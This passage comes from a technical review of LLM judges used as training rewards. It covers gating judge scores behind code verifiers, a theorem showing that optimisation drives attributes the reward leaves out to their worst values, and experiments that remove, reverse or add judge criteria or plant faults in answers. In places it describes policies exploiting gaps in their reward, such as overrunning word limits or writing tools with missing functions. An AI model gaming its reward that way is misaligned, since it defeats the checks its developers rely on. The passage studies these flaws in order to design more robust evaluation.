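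Tam and colleagues also suggest a stricter design in which the judge only breaks ties among passing outputs. Under plain gating, the judge's score can still outweigh the test score. A valid tool earns 1 point for structure, up to 1 for test questions and up to 0.5 from the judge. One that answers four of eight test questions correctly and gets a perfect judge score earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, while one that answers six correctly and gets a judge score of 0.4 earns 1 + 0.75 + 0.2 = 1.95. If the judge only breaks ties, the tool with six correct answers wins. A designer can get this ordering by giving the judge a weight below 0.125, the value of one test question.

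The drawback of both designs is that a group of eight failures gets eight equal rewards, which provide no training signal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore do nearly the opposite of gating. They train on the verifier's result when a group contains both passes and failures, and use a learned model, which scores individual reasoning steps, only when every answer fails. They report average accuracy gains of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

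*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) keeps a learned score for all outputs but confines it to one of two bands, depending on whether a verifier accepts the answer. If each band extends 0.1 either side of its centre, rejected answers score between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted answers between 0.9 and 1.1, so no rejected answer can outrank an accepted one. On mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, a model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for one trained on the verifier alone and 54.6 on the learned score alone.

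These results are a good reason not to gate automatically when the verifier tests something difficult. A failed proof may contain several correct steps, and the scorers in both papers were trained to recognise good mathematics. A judge whose prompt omits a constraint has no comparable basis for judging how close an output came to satisfying it. Verifiers also make mistakes. One that Tao and colleagues tested recognised only 10.1% of the correct answers in a set of hard-to-check problems, and gating on its verdicts would have discarded the judge's credit for the other correct answers. Gating does little harm for a rule such as "the function in the schema must exist", where code gives a reliable answer and most outputs pass.

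Gating still lets the judge cause violations in one way. The judge may score valid replies of 99 words higher than valid replies of 60, and a policy that learns to write close to the limit will sometimes go over it. The verifier penalises the replies that go over, but the judge may still reward valid replies for being close to the limit.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about rewards that leave something out. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives an AI system a reward that depends on only J of them, with J less than L. They assume that:

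- the person's utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises;
- a resource constraint, also continuous and rising in every attribute, limits which combinations are possible;
- each attribute has a lower bound;
- the reward is continuous and rises with each attribute that it includes;
- the system optimises completely, pushing the reward as close to its highest possible value as it can get.

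If the system settles in a final state, every attribute that the reward omits ends at its lower bound. Otherwise, the system could lower such an attribute further and increase its reward by using the freed resources on an attribute that the reward includes.

The main theorem assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Then for any u, however low, and any omitted attribute, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower, provided that attribute's lower bound is low enough. This guarantee holds only if the sets are compact. Diminishing returns ensure compactness if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, the utility gained per unit of resource never rises and tends to zero as an attribute grows, and the resources needed per unit increase in an attribute stay above some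 positive minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can total at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A system rewarded only for the sum of revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and drops the others to zero, for a utility of 14.1. If the attributes started at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the system would have lowered utility from 16 to 14.1. The loss is limited because the lower bounds are zero.

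The theorem applies only partly to LLM judges. It concerns the whole reward, so a constraint that the judge's prompt omits but the verifier scores is not an omitted attribute. The theorem fits better when a policy is trained on the judge's score alone and the judge is insensitive to the missing rule. Even then, the theorem assumes that more of an attribute is always better, whereas hard constraints are usually either met or unmet. Real training also stops long before complete optimisation.

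The assumption about shared resources matters most. Extra words leave room for extra advice, so a word limit competes with helpfulness, and the theorem's logic suggests that a policy will exceed the limit if its reward omits it. Writing the correct function name in a schema takes no more effort than writing a wrong one, so leaving that rule out of the reward removes the incentive to follow it without creating one to break it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the naming errors that appeared in SMITH.

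Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the system must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, provided the reward otherwise matches the person's utility. Gating works similarly, because the policy can earn the judge's credit only with outputs that satisfy the verifier's constraints. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to revise the reward regularly so that it covers whatever the person currently cares about most. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

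## Experiments that remove or change the criteria in the judge's prompt

The most direct way to test how much a judge relies on its prompt is to have it score the same outputs under different instructions. Suppose the company deletes the line about tone from its support judge's prompt and the scores hardly change. The judge may be able to assess tone without the line, or it may not have been applying the line in the first place. The first explanation would reassure a team whose prompt omits a rule, but the second would be bad news even for a team whose prompt is complete.

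### Deleting the criteria and the reference answer

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran this test with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Their main benchmark, BIGGEN-Bench, covers nine kinds of task, including reasoning and tool use, and has human-written criteria. The complete prompt contained the task, the response, a reference answer worth 5 points, a statement of what to assess and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The judge wrote feedback and then gave a score. Yamauchi and colleagues sampled five scores per response and correlated their average with human scores. They also measured how well the five scores agreed, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scoring.

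| Prompt | GPT-4o, correlation with humans | GPT-4o, consistency | Llama, correlation with humans | Llama, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| No criteria | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
| No reference answer | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

Both judges used the criteria, but they also got much of the same information from the reference answer. Deleting the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation by 0.075 with the reference answer in the prompt and by 0.151 without it. Llama's correlation fell by 0.086 and 0.235 respectively. An experiment that deletes the criteria but keeps a reference answer will therefore underestimate how much the judge depends on information in its prompt.

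With neither criteria nor reference, GPT-4o's correlation with humans fell by more than a quarter, but its five scores agreed with each other almost as well as before. It was applying a stable standard that differed from the human raters' standard. A team that only checks whether its judge gives the same score twice would not notice the difference. When GPT-4o gave scores without writing feedback first, removing the criteria lowered its consistency from 0.912 to 0.818. Perhaps writing feedback lets the judge settle on its own criteria.

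A second benchmark, EvalBiasBench, tests unmentioned faults more directly. It includes answers that exploit judges' known biases, and Yamauchi and colleagues had GPT-4o write criteria that would lead a judge to mark those answers down. Without these criteria, consistency fell from 0.865 to 0.839 for GPT-4o and from 0.768 to 0.725 for Llama. They suggest that a judge with no explicit instruction to penalise such answers may score them partly at random. However, they report only consistency on this benchmark, not the change in these answers' scores, which would have shown whether the judges stopped penalising them.

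### How much of a criterion a judge needs

Yamauchi and colleagues also deleted some of the five score descriptions. Keeping only the descriptions of scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with humans, though the difference from keeping all five was small. A judge can apparently score responses in the middle of the scale when its prompt describes only the best and worst.

An older paper, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025), varied the amount of detail in the prompt more widely. It used eight datasets with human scores on 34 qualities, such as fluency and completeness, and gave the judges no reference answers. One prompt asked only for a quality rating from 1 to 5. A more specific prompt named the particular quality to rate, and the full rubric also defined it and described each score.

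GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with humans was 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full rubric. The name alone produced nearly all of the gain, presumably because coherence and fluency came up often in the model's training data. The two smallest judges, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained more than 0.05 from the full rubric, while Phi-3 Medium did worse with the full rubric than with the name.

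This result would not carry over to the company's word limit. A judge can get most of what a rater means by "coherence" from the name alone, but it cannot get a limit of 100 words from the name "length". Without a reference answer, GPT-4o gained 0.151 from BIGGEN-Bench's task-specific criteria, while GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.055 from full rubrics for mostly familiar qualities. This gap is consistent with specific criteria helping more, but the two studies also differ in their models and tasks, so specificity may explain only part of it.

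The averages in Murugadoss and colleagues also conceal large differences between qualities:

| Quality | Generic prompt | Name added | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.486 | 0.749 | 0.928 |
| Insightfulness | 0.327 | 0.444 | 0.339 |
| Fluency | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| Completeness | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Metacognition | 0.454 | 0.436 | 0.330 |

The harmlessness row's apparently strong evidence that some rules need spelling out may rest on very few answers. Murugadoss and colleagues also tried using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, instead of a judge's scores. Its correlation with the human harmlessness scores was 1.000. They attribute this to models' training against harmful content, but a perfect correlation is hard to believe unless the sample is very small.

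The metacognition row shows that more instruction can make a judge worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, also concludes that poor rubrics written by language models can be worse than no rubric. So if a team deletes its rubric and the average hardly changes, the rubric may have been helping with some qualities and hurting with others.

### Judges that apply their own standards

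A judge that ignores its criteria must be scoring by some other standard. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) investigated that standard in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation). They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a model trained for grading, to score texts on one quality at a time. They then rewrote the texts to introduce faults that should affect some qualities but not others.

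The judges penalised faults that the stated criterion did not cover. When a summary contradicted its source, GPT-3.5 lowered its non-contradiction score by 3.68 points on a five-point scale. It also lowered the fluency score by 2.80 points, although the sentences read just as well. Spelling mistakes lowered the fluency score by 3.27 points and the non-contradiction score by 1.22, although spelling has nothing to do with contradiction. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at penalising the faults its criterion covered, but worse at disregarding the others.

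The pattern persisted when Hu and colleagues cut the criterion down to its name or left it empty. Telling the judges to rely only on the stated criterion brought slight, unstable improvements. Hu and colleagues conclude that these models are sensitive to grammar and contradiction by default. These results contradict the general form of Tam and colleagues' claim, since the judges penalised faults that nobody had told them to look for.

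The same default standard also made GPT-3.5 overlook faults that its criteria did cover. The detailed definition of fluency required sentences to be non-repetitive, but adding repetition lowered the fluency score by only 0.20. Human annotators also tended to overlook repetition. Deleting a sentence from a summary lowered the informativeness score by 0.11. A missing ticket number is more like a deleted sentence than a contradiction, so a judge's harsh scores for contradictions are poor evidence that it would notice the missing number.

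Definitions did matter for "non-hallucination", an uncommon term in evaluations of text. That fits the view that judges already know familiar qualities and need definitions only for unfamiliar ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper by Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), takes a harsher view. It cites Hu and colleagues as evidence that judges often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Both views are partly right about these models, but the models date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer judges may follow narrow instructions better.

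### Reversing the criteria

Reversing a criterion, unlike removing it, can show whether a judge would follow a criterion that conflicts with its own standard. A judge that follows the reversed criterion should change its verdict on the same answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. They kept the conversation and the answer fixed, reversed one criterion and ran the judge again. The verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma 7B and 32.2% for answers written by Llama 3.1 8B. The judge in both tests was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

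These percentages suggest a judge that largely ignores its criteria, but the full counts are harder to interpret:

| Verdicts on the same answer under the two criteria | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One "satisfied", one "violated" | 168 | 322 |
| "Satisfied" both times | 8 | 31 |
| "Violated" both times | 824 | 646 |

Nearly all the failures to flip are double violations, and a double violation can be correct. Suppose one criterion requires the reply to say that the company has approved a refund, and the reversed version requires it to say that the company has refused one. A reply that never mentions the refund violates both. Only some pairs, such as "contains a ticket number" and "contains no ticket number", guarantee that every reply meets exactly one of the two.

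Another language model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand to confirm that the meaning had been reversed, but they do not report how often inspectors agreed. Even when the meaning is reversed, an answer could fail both criteria in a pair, so their assumption that the verdict should flip every time is too strict.

Even so, the counts give little evidence that the judge understood the reversed criteria. If it had, almost no answer should have passed both versions. Eight of Gemma's answers and 31 of Llama's did, close to the roughly 7 and 29 expected by chance if the two verdicts were unrelated. The wording did affect the verdicts. If the judge had ignored the criterion entirely, answers that passed once would have passed again, and very few did. The judge may also have answered "violated" whenever it was unsure.

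In a companion test, Bagaria and colleagues changed the answer and kept the criterion fixed. The verdict moved in the wrong direction in 17.8% of 493 pairs, so either the judge or the constructed pairs were unreliable. Results from this judge don't justify conclusions about much stronger ones.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion's text alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. This result is possible even if the judge considered the answers. Under any competent judge, most answers will fail a criterion that demands an obscure detail, and a classifier can learn which criteria are demanding. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this explanation and ran the reversals partly to address it.

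### Rearranging the criteria and adding lists of failures

Other experiments keep the criteria but change how the judge receives them. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting a judge to score one answer at a time, using five language models and four benchmarks with experts' grades. Putting the whole rubric in a single prompt most reduced the normalised mean absolute error between the judge's scores and the experts', by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse. A list of items sometimes helped with small models or long rubrics, and automated methods of improving the prompt often added noise.

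Dev and colleagues' result counts against Rao and Callison-Burch's preference for separate criteria. Holistic grading may do better because a judge grading the whole answer can take account of faults that no criterion lists, as an expert would. But separate grading might also do worse because errors on individual criteria add up, or because the combining formula weights the criteria differently from an expert. Dev and colleagues compared grading methods, not rubrics with missing rules, so their result supports holistic prompts in general but doesn't show that such prompts catch omitted constraints.

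*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI companions, contains something close to a natural experiment. Three LLM judges scored conversations on ten capabilities, but their prompt listed typical failures for only four: emotional validation, holding ambiguity, responsiveness to the user's emotional needs, and calibrated challenge. For calibrated challenge, one listed failure was agreeing with a user who says they will always be alone. If such lists make judges stricter, poor companions should lose more points on these four capabilities than on the other six.

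Some of the results fit. Models designed for role-play had their largest deficits on holding ambiguity, calibrated challenge and validation, which all have lists, and their smallest on positive resonance and safety, which have none. But emotion regulation, which has no list, was one of the two weakest capabilities even among the best models. The capabilities also differ in difficulty, and the judges separately flagged 18 harmful patterns, several of which overlap with the lists. These scores therefore cannot show what the lists contributed. Deleting the four lists and having the same judges rescore the same conversations would test this.

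### Distinguishing prior knowledge from neglect

An experimenter can distinguish between the two explanations for unchanged scores by testing one rule under several prompts. For example, the experimenter could use two copies of a support reply that are identical except that one lacks the ticket number. The table shows how the copy without the number should score relative to the other.

| Type of judge | Prompt omits the rule | Prompt requires the number | Prompt forbids the number |
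|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a number and follows the prompt | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Expects a number and ignores the prompt | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Has no expectation and follows the prompt | Same | Lower | Higher |
| Has no expectation and ignores the prompt | Same | Same | Same |

Experiments that only delete criteria cover just the first two columns of results. In those columns, a judge that penalises missing ticket numbers by default gives the same results whether or not it follows the prompt. The reversed rule in the last column distinguishes the two cases, but a judge may reasonably treat a rule forbidding ticket numbers as a mistake.

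Arbitrary rules allow a cleaner test, because the judge cannot know them in advance. The experimenter can have the judge score the same 120-word reply twice, first with a stated limit of 100 words and then with a limit of 150. If the score is lower under the 100-word limit, the judge is using the prompt. If the scores are the same, the judge may be ignoring the limit or may be unable to count the words. Adding "this reply has 120 words" to both prompts would help separate those causes.

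Some of a judge's behaviour depends on the rubric as much as on the model. *PReMISE* (2026), a framework for auditing judges, treats the model and its rubric as a single instrument because the same model with a different rubric is a different evaluator. One question it identifies for testing a rubric is whether the rubric adds information beyond the opinion the judge would give without it. For omitted constraints, a team has to ask this about each rule separately, because a rubric can add a lot of information overall but none about a word limit, for example.

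### Why average agreement can hide blindness to a rare rule

Most of these studies measure success by correlation with human scores over many outputs. If few outputs break a rule, a judge that ignores the rule barely lowers that correlation. Suppose a judge and a group of experts score 1,000 replies, with scores spread evenly from 1 to 5. They agree perfectly except on ten replies that lack a ticket number. The experts give those ten a 1 for the omission, while the judge scores them only on their other merits. If the judge's scores for those ten are also spread evenly from 1 to 5, the correlation is still 0.985.

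The same complete failure to enforce a hard constraint would lower a judge's correlation from 0.67 to 0.66. Yamauchi and colleagues found an increase about three times as large, from 0.635 to 0.666, when they averaged five of GPT-4o's scores instead of taking a single deterministic one. A routine choice about sampling can therefore change the correlation more than this failure does.

During training, a violation may also be rare when the team tests the judge but become common soon afterwards. The SMITH policy wrote no tools with missing functions at step 5 and 26 at step 6. If the team had validated its judge on the step 5 outputs, a complete failure to detect missing functions could not have affected the result.

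A team can avoid this by measuring the judge's sensitivity to each rule separately, but that requires enough replies that break each rule. If one reply in a hundred lacks a ticket number, collecting 200 natural examples takes about 20,000 replies. Deleting the number from 200 good replies takes much less work.

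## Experiments that plant faults in the answers

An experimenter can delete the ticket number from 200 good replies to make 200 pairs that differ in one known respect. The same judge then scores both replies in each pair with the same prompt. The detection rate is the share of pairs in which the damaged reply scores lower, and sensitivity measures how much lower it scores. A judge that always takes off half a point for the fault has a detection rate of 100%, but a reply that breaks a hard constraint still keeps most of its score.

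Some damaged replies will score lower by chance, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Experimenters estimate the false-alarm rate by also making harmless edits, such as paraphrases, and counting how often the score falls. If it falls for 40% of damaged replies and 30% of paraphrased ones, the judge has noticed far fewer faults than the 40% suggests. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library for testing judges, generates both kinds of edit. In its preliminary tests of four judges on four benchmarks, no judge was reliable on all four, and changes to formatting, wording or length could cause failures.

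### Faults that no criterion named

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is an early large study of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then made damaged copies of the answers, using 22 kinds of fault. Graduate students checked the copies by hand. The final set has 1,884 damaged answers and 516 with harmless edits.

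In one test, GPT-4 Turbo received only the user's request and an answer, and had to give an explanation and a score. The prompt contained no rubric and didn't name any quality to assess.

| Planted fault | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Incoherent passages | 90% |
| Wrong calculations | 77% |
| Doing less than the user asked | 57% |
| A fact turned into its opposite | 54% |
| Ignoring the requested format | 42% |
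| A crucial fact deleted | 36% |
| Misspellings | 20% |
| Unwarranted assumptions about the request | 15% |

The judge caught about half of the faults, but it also changed its score for 29% of the harmless edits. Its results for misspellings and unwarranted assumptions are therefore no better than noise, though this comparison is rough because many harmless edits were full paraphrases, which change more words than a few misspellings do. Its results for incoherence and wrong calculations are far above the noise, even though nobody had told it to look for either. This is further evidence against the general form of Tam and colleagues' claim.

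The judge caught some faults more often than others, even among those any competent reader would recognise. A deleted fact, such as a ticket number, leaves no visible error, so the judge has to work out what should have been there. The judge also missed most violations of the format rules when asked only for a general score, even though it could read those rules in the user's request.

### Naming the relevant quality

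Doddapaneni and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that named the quality each group of faults damaged. The prompt for factual questions, for example, asked about hallucination, meaning fabricated content. Other prompts supplied a rubric, or asked the judge to compare the original answer with the damaged one. The table shows the percentage of faults that GPT-4 Turbo caught, and the last column shows its false alarms on harmless edits.

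| Prompt | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, nothing named | 43 | 46 | 43 | 75 | 29 |
| One answer, quality named | 17 | 26 | 25 | 62 | 4 |
| One answer, rubric | 15 | 27 | 20 | 67 | 4 |
| Two answers, nothing named | 23 | 54 | 33 | 65 | 26 |
| Two answers, quality named | 36 | 56 | 41 | 73 | 29 |

(The 62 comes from the study's own counts, 308 of 494. Its summary implies 57, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

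The last column casts doubt on Doddapaneni and colleagues' conclusion that simpler prompts work better when the judge scores one answer at a time. Naming the quality lowered overall detection from about 51% to 33%, but it also lowered false alarms from 29% to 4%. The gap between the two rates, a better measure of how well the judge detected faults, grew from 22 to 29 points. The judge changed its score less often, whether or not the answer contained a planted fault. One likely cause is the rubric prompts' 1-to-3 scale, which leaves no room for a small deduction, although widening it to 1 to 5 helped only slightly.

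The judge's explanations also suggest that it sometimes detects a fault without deducting points. When the prompt named hallucination, the score did not fall for 356 damaged factual answers. According to a second model that read the explanations, the judge had reported an error in 111 of those cases.

The pairwise results have no such problem with the scale. There, naming the quality raised detection in all four groups, with only a small rise in false alarms. But the factual group contains an instructive exception:

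| Fault in a factual answer | Two answers, nothing named | Two answers, hallucination named |
|---|---|---|
| Fact turned into its opposite | 43% | 67% |
| Wrong name | 53% | 69% |
| Wrong number | 48% | 61% |
| Incorrect fact added | 55% | 60% |
| Fact swapped for a similar wrong one | 81% | 64% |
| Crucial fact deleted | 35% | 7% |

Detection improved for four of the five kinds of false statement but fell sharply for deleted facts. Ignoring deletions is reasonable for a judge told to look for fabrication, because a deletion fabricates nothing. Naming one quality apparently made the judge ignore a fault that it would sometimes have penalised under a vaguer prompt. This is worrying for a team with an incomplete rubric, because the rules it includes may make the judge less likely to penalise the faults it leaves out. The result comes from 69 deletions and one judge from 2024, so it needs repeating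 with newer models.

In a third format, the judge saw the original answer as a reference, and a fault counted as caught if the damaged answer got less than full marks. By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo caught 96% of reasoning faults and 89% of factual ones. However, a judge can score well on this measure by rarely giving full marks. Llama 3 70B caught 95% or more in every group, but it withheld full marks from 87% of the answers with harmless edits.

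### Irrelevant filler

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) planted faults in answers to HealthBench, the medical benchmark with clinicians' criteria, and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They damaged a growing share of each answer's sentences by reversing meanings, deleting text or adding irrelevant material. Reversing meanings lowered scores steeply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Adding irrelevant material had much less effect. Often more than 35% of the sentences had to be affected before the score fell by a quarter.

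A slope and a threshold are hard to compare directly. If a slope of −0.38 means that reversing every sentence would lower the score by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, an answer that starts at 0.5 loses a quarter of its score when a third of its sentences are reversed. The difference between reversal and filler on HealthBench may then be modest, but *RubricRobustness* describes the graders as reliably catching reversed meanings and often failing to penalise filler.

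The pattern is consistent with the rubrics not mentioning filler. An answer fails a criterion such as "tells the patient to see a doctor within 24 hours" if the advice is reversed, but still passes if three irrelevant paragraphs follow the advice. If no other criterion concerns relevance, adding filler cannot lower a weighted sum of the verdicts. A judge might also fail to penalise filler that a criterion does forbid, perhaps because it treats extra text as harmless. Comparing questions whose rubrics mention relevance or length with those whose rubrics mention neither would distinguish between these explanations.

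A reviewer that is not restricted to a rubric might do better. *Rubricon* relies on this to look for gaps in a rubric. One model writes deliberately weak answers that the current rubric may miss. Another is given only the task and one of these answers, and lists concrete defects. A further model call writes new criteria for any relevant defects that the rubric does not cover. In a second probe, a model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion, and the reviewer lists what is still missing.

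When used to rank strong models' answers, the finished rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics 9% more than rubrics from the best alternative method did. The pipeline's other steps also contributed to that gain, so it doesn't measure how many defects the reviewer found. The reviewer's task is also easier than a judge's in one respect, because its prompt asks it to find faults. A judge asked for a score may notice the same fault and still not deduct a point for it.

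### Named rules, one at a time and all at once

Recent judges can do very well at checking arbitrary rules when the prompt states the rule and asks about nothing else. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SEQUOR* while building a benchmark of long conversations. They collected constraints such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real users' requests and paired 500 of them with 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each wrote one answer that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. Four judges then decided whether each answer satisfied the constraint.

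The judges caught between 98.1% and 98.8% of the violations, but accepted only 84.9% to 91.1% of the answers meant to comply. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since a model told to avoid pronouns can still use them, and Canaverde and colleagues checked only a subset of the answers by hand.

A judge could not have inferred most of these rules, because Canaverde and colleagues had discarded any constraint that models tended to satisfy without being asked. But they had also discarded constraints on which three judges often disagreed, and they later tested those same three judges and one other. The violations were probably blatant too, because they were deliberate. A model told to exceed a 100-word limit may write 300 words, whereas a policy in training is more likely to write 108.

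Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, found a much less reliable judge in a harder test. Each of their 820 items has a writing instruction with two to ten constraints, including word counts, required keywords, topic and tone. The output breaks the instruction in 429 items. The judge sees both and gives one verdict on whether the output follows the whole instruction. Every method in the table uses GPT-4.1.

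| Method | Faulty outputs passed (of 429) | Valid outputs rejected (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole instruction | 347 | 2 |
| Automatically optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 |
| Debate between three roles | 117 | 60 |
| Separate verdict on each constraint | 81 | 49 |
| Separate verdicts, with code for the exact rules | 23 | 18 |

The plain judge missed 81% of the faulty outputs even though every broken rule was in its prompt. With the optimised prompt, the judge caught most of them, but only by becoming so strict that it rejected 44% of the valid outputs. Asking about each constraint separately worked much better, and checking the exact rules with code worked better still. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 estimated word counts instead of counting, a weakness Peng and colleagues also found in older judges.

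The choice of judge mattered as much as the method. DeepSeek-R1's precision and recall with the plain prompt imply that it passed only about 52 of the 429 faulty outputs, though it rejected about 114 valid ones. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so its 81% miss rate is not a good estimate for current judges.

Canaverde and colleagues' judges caught nearly all the planted faults, while GPT-4.1 caught few. The length of the list of constraints does not seem to explain the difference, because Su and colleagues saw no clear trend between two constraints and ten. More likely, GPT-4.1 faced subtler violations, more of which required counting, and giving a single verdict let it approve a text that was on topic and in the right tone without checking the rest.

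In Su and colleagues' test, separate verdicts enforced the listed rules better, but they also leave a judge little room to penalise omitted ones.

### Violations that the judge cannot see

A judge may be given a rule, interpret it correctly and still miss a violation because the evidence is not in its prompt. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example in *OpenComputer*, which uses natural mistakes instead of planted ones. They built 1,000 tasks for AI agents that operate desktop software, and a verifier that reads each program's state directly. For 120 completed tasks, they compared this verifier and an LLM judge with human annotators. The verifier and the judge used the same checklist, so no rule was missing from the judge's instructions.

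| | Agreement with humans on whole tasks | Agreement on single checklist items |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |
| Verifier | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |

The judge worked from the agent's record of its actions and from screenshots, and it could request more screenshots. Some mistakes barely show in a screenshot. An agent may type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or change a field inside a collapsed panel. In a terminal, the decisive line may have scrolled out of view. The verifier reads the cell or the file directly.

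The comparison somewhat favours the verifier. Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that code could check, leaving out 17 that needed a visual judgement, such as whether an arrow connects two boxes. They had also repaired the verifier after comparing its results with an LLM evaluator's on practice tasks. Before the repairs, it agreed with humans 85.2% of the time and led the judge by about six points instead of fifteen.

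The same problem could affect the support replies. A judge that does not receive the customer's record cannot check whether the ticket number matches it, even if the prompt states that rule.

### Crossing the fault with the prompt

The results can be sorted by how the judge could have known the rule. They come from different judges and tasks, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| How the judge could know the rule | Violations | Share caught |
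|---|---|---|
| By inference from the task | Wrong calculations (Doddapaneni and colleagues) | 77% |
| By inference from the task | Misspellings (same study) | 20% |
| From the user's request, when asked for a general score | Ignored format (same study) | 42% |
| From the prompt, one rule at a time | Broken user constraints (Canaverde and colleagues) | 98–99% |
| From the prompt, one verdict on all the rules | Broken writing instructions (Su and colleagues, GPT-4.1) | 19% |
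| In no way, because the rule is arbitrary and omitted | None tested | Unknown |

The last row matters most to a team with a verifier. The argument from identical inputs shows that a judge cannot tell two different unstated limits apart, but it does not show what judges do when a reply breaks a rule missing from their prompt. None of these studies plants a violation of one exact rule and then scores the same pairs with and without that rule in the prompt. Doddapaneni and colleagues come closest, but their prompts name a broad quality, such as hallucination, rather than the exact rule.

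The missing experiment is a two-by-two design. The experimenter has each judge score the original and the damaged reply under two prompts, which are identical except that one includes the line "The reply must contain the customer's ticket number." The average scores might look like this:

| | Line omitted | Line included |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Ticket number deleted | 7.4 | 3.1 |
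| Sensitivity | 0.6 | 4.5 |

The effect of the line is the difference between the two sensitivities:

effect = 4.5 − 0.6 = 3.9.

All four scores are necessary. An experimenter who scored only the damaged replies would see a fall from 7.4 to 3.1 and attribute all 4.3 points to the line, but 0.4 of that comes from the longer prompt making the judge stricter with every reply. One who used only the complete prompt would find a sensitivity of 4.5 but could not tell how much of it would remain without the line.

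If Tam and colleagues are right, sensitivity in the first column should be zero for every kind of rule. If judges instead fill gaps by inference, it should be clearly positive for false promises, smaller for ticket numbers and about zero for arbitrary rules. A good arbitrary rule is one that a reply can break without becoming better or worse, such as signing off with "Regards" instead of "Best wishes".

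The experimenter should run holistic and per-criterion judges separately and include harmless edits to measure false alarms. With 200 pairs, each judge needs 800 calls per rule, and the standard error of a detection rate is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

Doddapaneni and colleagues released their damaged answers, so a team could write one exact line for each of the 22 faults and rerun the test with current judges. For arbitrary rules, Canaverde and colleagues' method produces pairs in which one answer obeys a constraint and the other breaks it. If a holistic judge scored both answers without seeing the constraint, the difference between the scores would be a first estimate for the empty row. However, a model wrote each answer from scratch, so the two differ in more than the constraint.

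## Experiments with scored examples in the judge's prompt

A team can add a missing rule to its judge's prompt in one sentence. Tam and colleagues recommend adding a scored counterexample as well. The judge prompt they print for SMITH contains one, labelled Example B. The task is to write a tool that solves polynomial equations, and the sample question has degree 5:

q⁵ + 21q⁴ + 44q³ + 45 = 0.

The tool in Example B is a tidy function called `solve_quadratic_equation`, with sensible names and three separate parameters. It solves equations only up to degree 2, so it is useless for this question. Example C answers the same question with ugly code that works. Its function takes the whole equation as one string, and its schema describes that string vaguely, but it uses a general solver that can handle any degree. The prompt tells the judge to score the two tools as follows, out of 5:

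| | Example B (tidy, cannot solve the equation) | Example C (ugly, can solve it) |
|---|---|---|
| Code clarity | 4 | 1 |
| Schema quality | 4 | 1 |
| Match between schema and code | 2 | 4 |
| Code correctness | 1 | 3 |
| Overall quality | 1 | 2 |

Each example comes with a written explanation. The prompt then calls Example B "the trap to avoid" and tells the judge to give no more than 2 for correctness if the approach cannot handle the task, however good the code looks.

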